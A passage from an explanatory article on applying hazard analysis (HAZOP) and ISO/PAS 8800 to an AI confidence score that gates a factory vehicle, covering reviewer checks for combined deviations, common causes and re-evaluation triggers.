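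According to Abbaspour and colleagues, the analysis should detect faults and errors that could break the AI safety requirements, find their causes, and support measures to prevent or reduce them, such as new requirements for the data, design or tests. These tasks closely match the worksheet's columns. Abbaspour and colleagues list HAZOP among the recommended methods, and the engineering software company Ansys also names it in its summary of clause 13. The specification doesn't require a guideword study, since it also allows other methods, such as fault trees.

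ISO (2024) limits the specification to series-production road vehicles, so the factory vehicle falls outside it. The team could still follow clause 13 voluntarily, but it would have to do a separate hazard analysis of the whole vehicle, because a study of the score can't replace one.

### Checks for the reviewer

Somebody who didn't take part in the study should review the worksheet, starting with deviations that happen together. The study covers one deviation at a time, but the factory could have an overconfident map and grey pallets in the same week. Alone, the map would add 400 wrong goes and the pallets 230. Together they would add 1,030, because the pallets also double the number of mistakes among the answers that the map wrongly lets through.

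Two deviations can also hide each other. If the grey pallets arrive while the map is underconfident, the gate passes only answers with a score of 0.999, and there are 160 wrong goes, fewer than the intended 230. An audit of the goes therefore looks reassuring. When an engineer repairs the map to reduce the stops, wrong goes rise to 460. The five main guidewords make only ten pairs, so the reviewer can consider every pair.

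The reviewer should then look for causes that make both the answer and the score wrong. When the scores work as intended, the gate stops 800 of the 1,030 wrong answers and misses about 22%. In the loading aisle, about 20% of answers are wrong and 20% lead to wrong goes, because the grey sheets that cause the mistakes also cause the high scores. Multiplying the aisle's error rate by the gate's usual miss rate would put wrong goes at only 4.5% of answers there. For each cause of a wrong answer that the team has listed, the reviewer should ask what it does to the score, and then to the lidar and the operator.

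*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) proposes tests of how well a decision-maker understands an AI system's risks, and a factory could adapt them for its reviewer. In one test, an expert secretly prepares changes, such as a bypassed gate, half as many human overseers or an unvalidated model update, and the decision-maker has to predict how each would change the hazards. In another, the decision-maker looks for an unknown number of errors planted in a plausible analysis. For the vehicle, a planted error could be a table that counts the remote override and the emergency stop as independent. In a third test, the decision-maker has 90 minutes to apply guidewords without automated help and find objections missing from the record.

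The worksheet should also state what will cause the team to repeat the study. Clause 14 of ISO/PAS 8800 covers re-evaluation during operation, and Abbaspour and colleagues report that a modified AI system needs new approval before it returns to use. For the factory vehicle, the list of triggers could be:

- a new model, calibration map, threshold or camera
- a change in the factory, such as new pallets, a polished floor or people walking in the aisles
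- a collision, or a wrong go that no row of the worksheet explains
- a failure to meet any of the testable requirements
- a new consumer of the score.

Chambers warns that both periodic and triggered reviews can miss some risks that change over time, so the factory should keep testing the requirements between studies. A new consumer of the score is the easiest trigger to overlook, because the model and its scores stay the same. When the factory adds the lidar, previously harmless scores of 0.999 that should be 0.99 become dangerous, even though every test at the old gate still passes.
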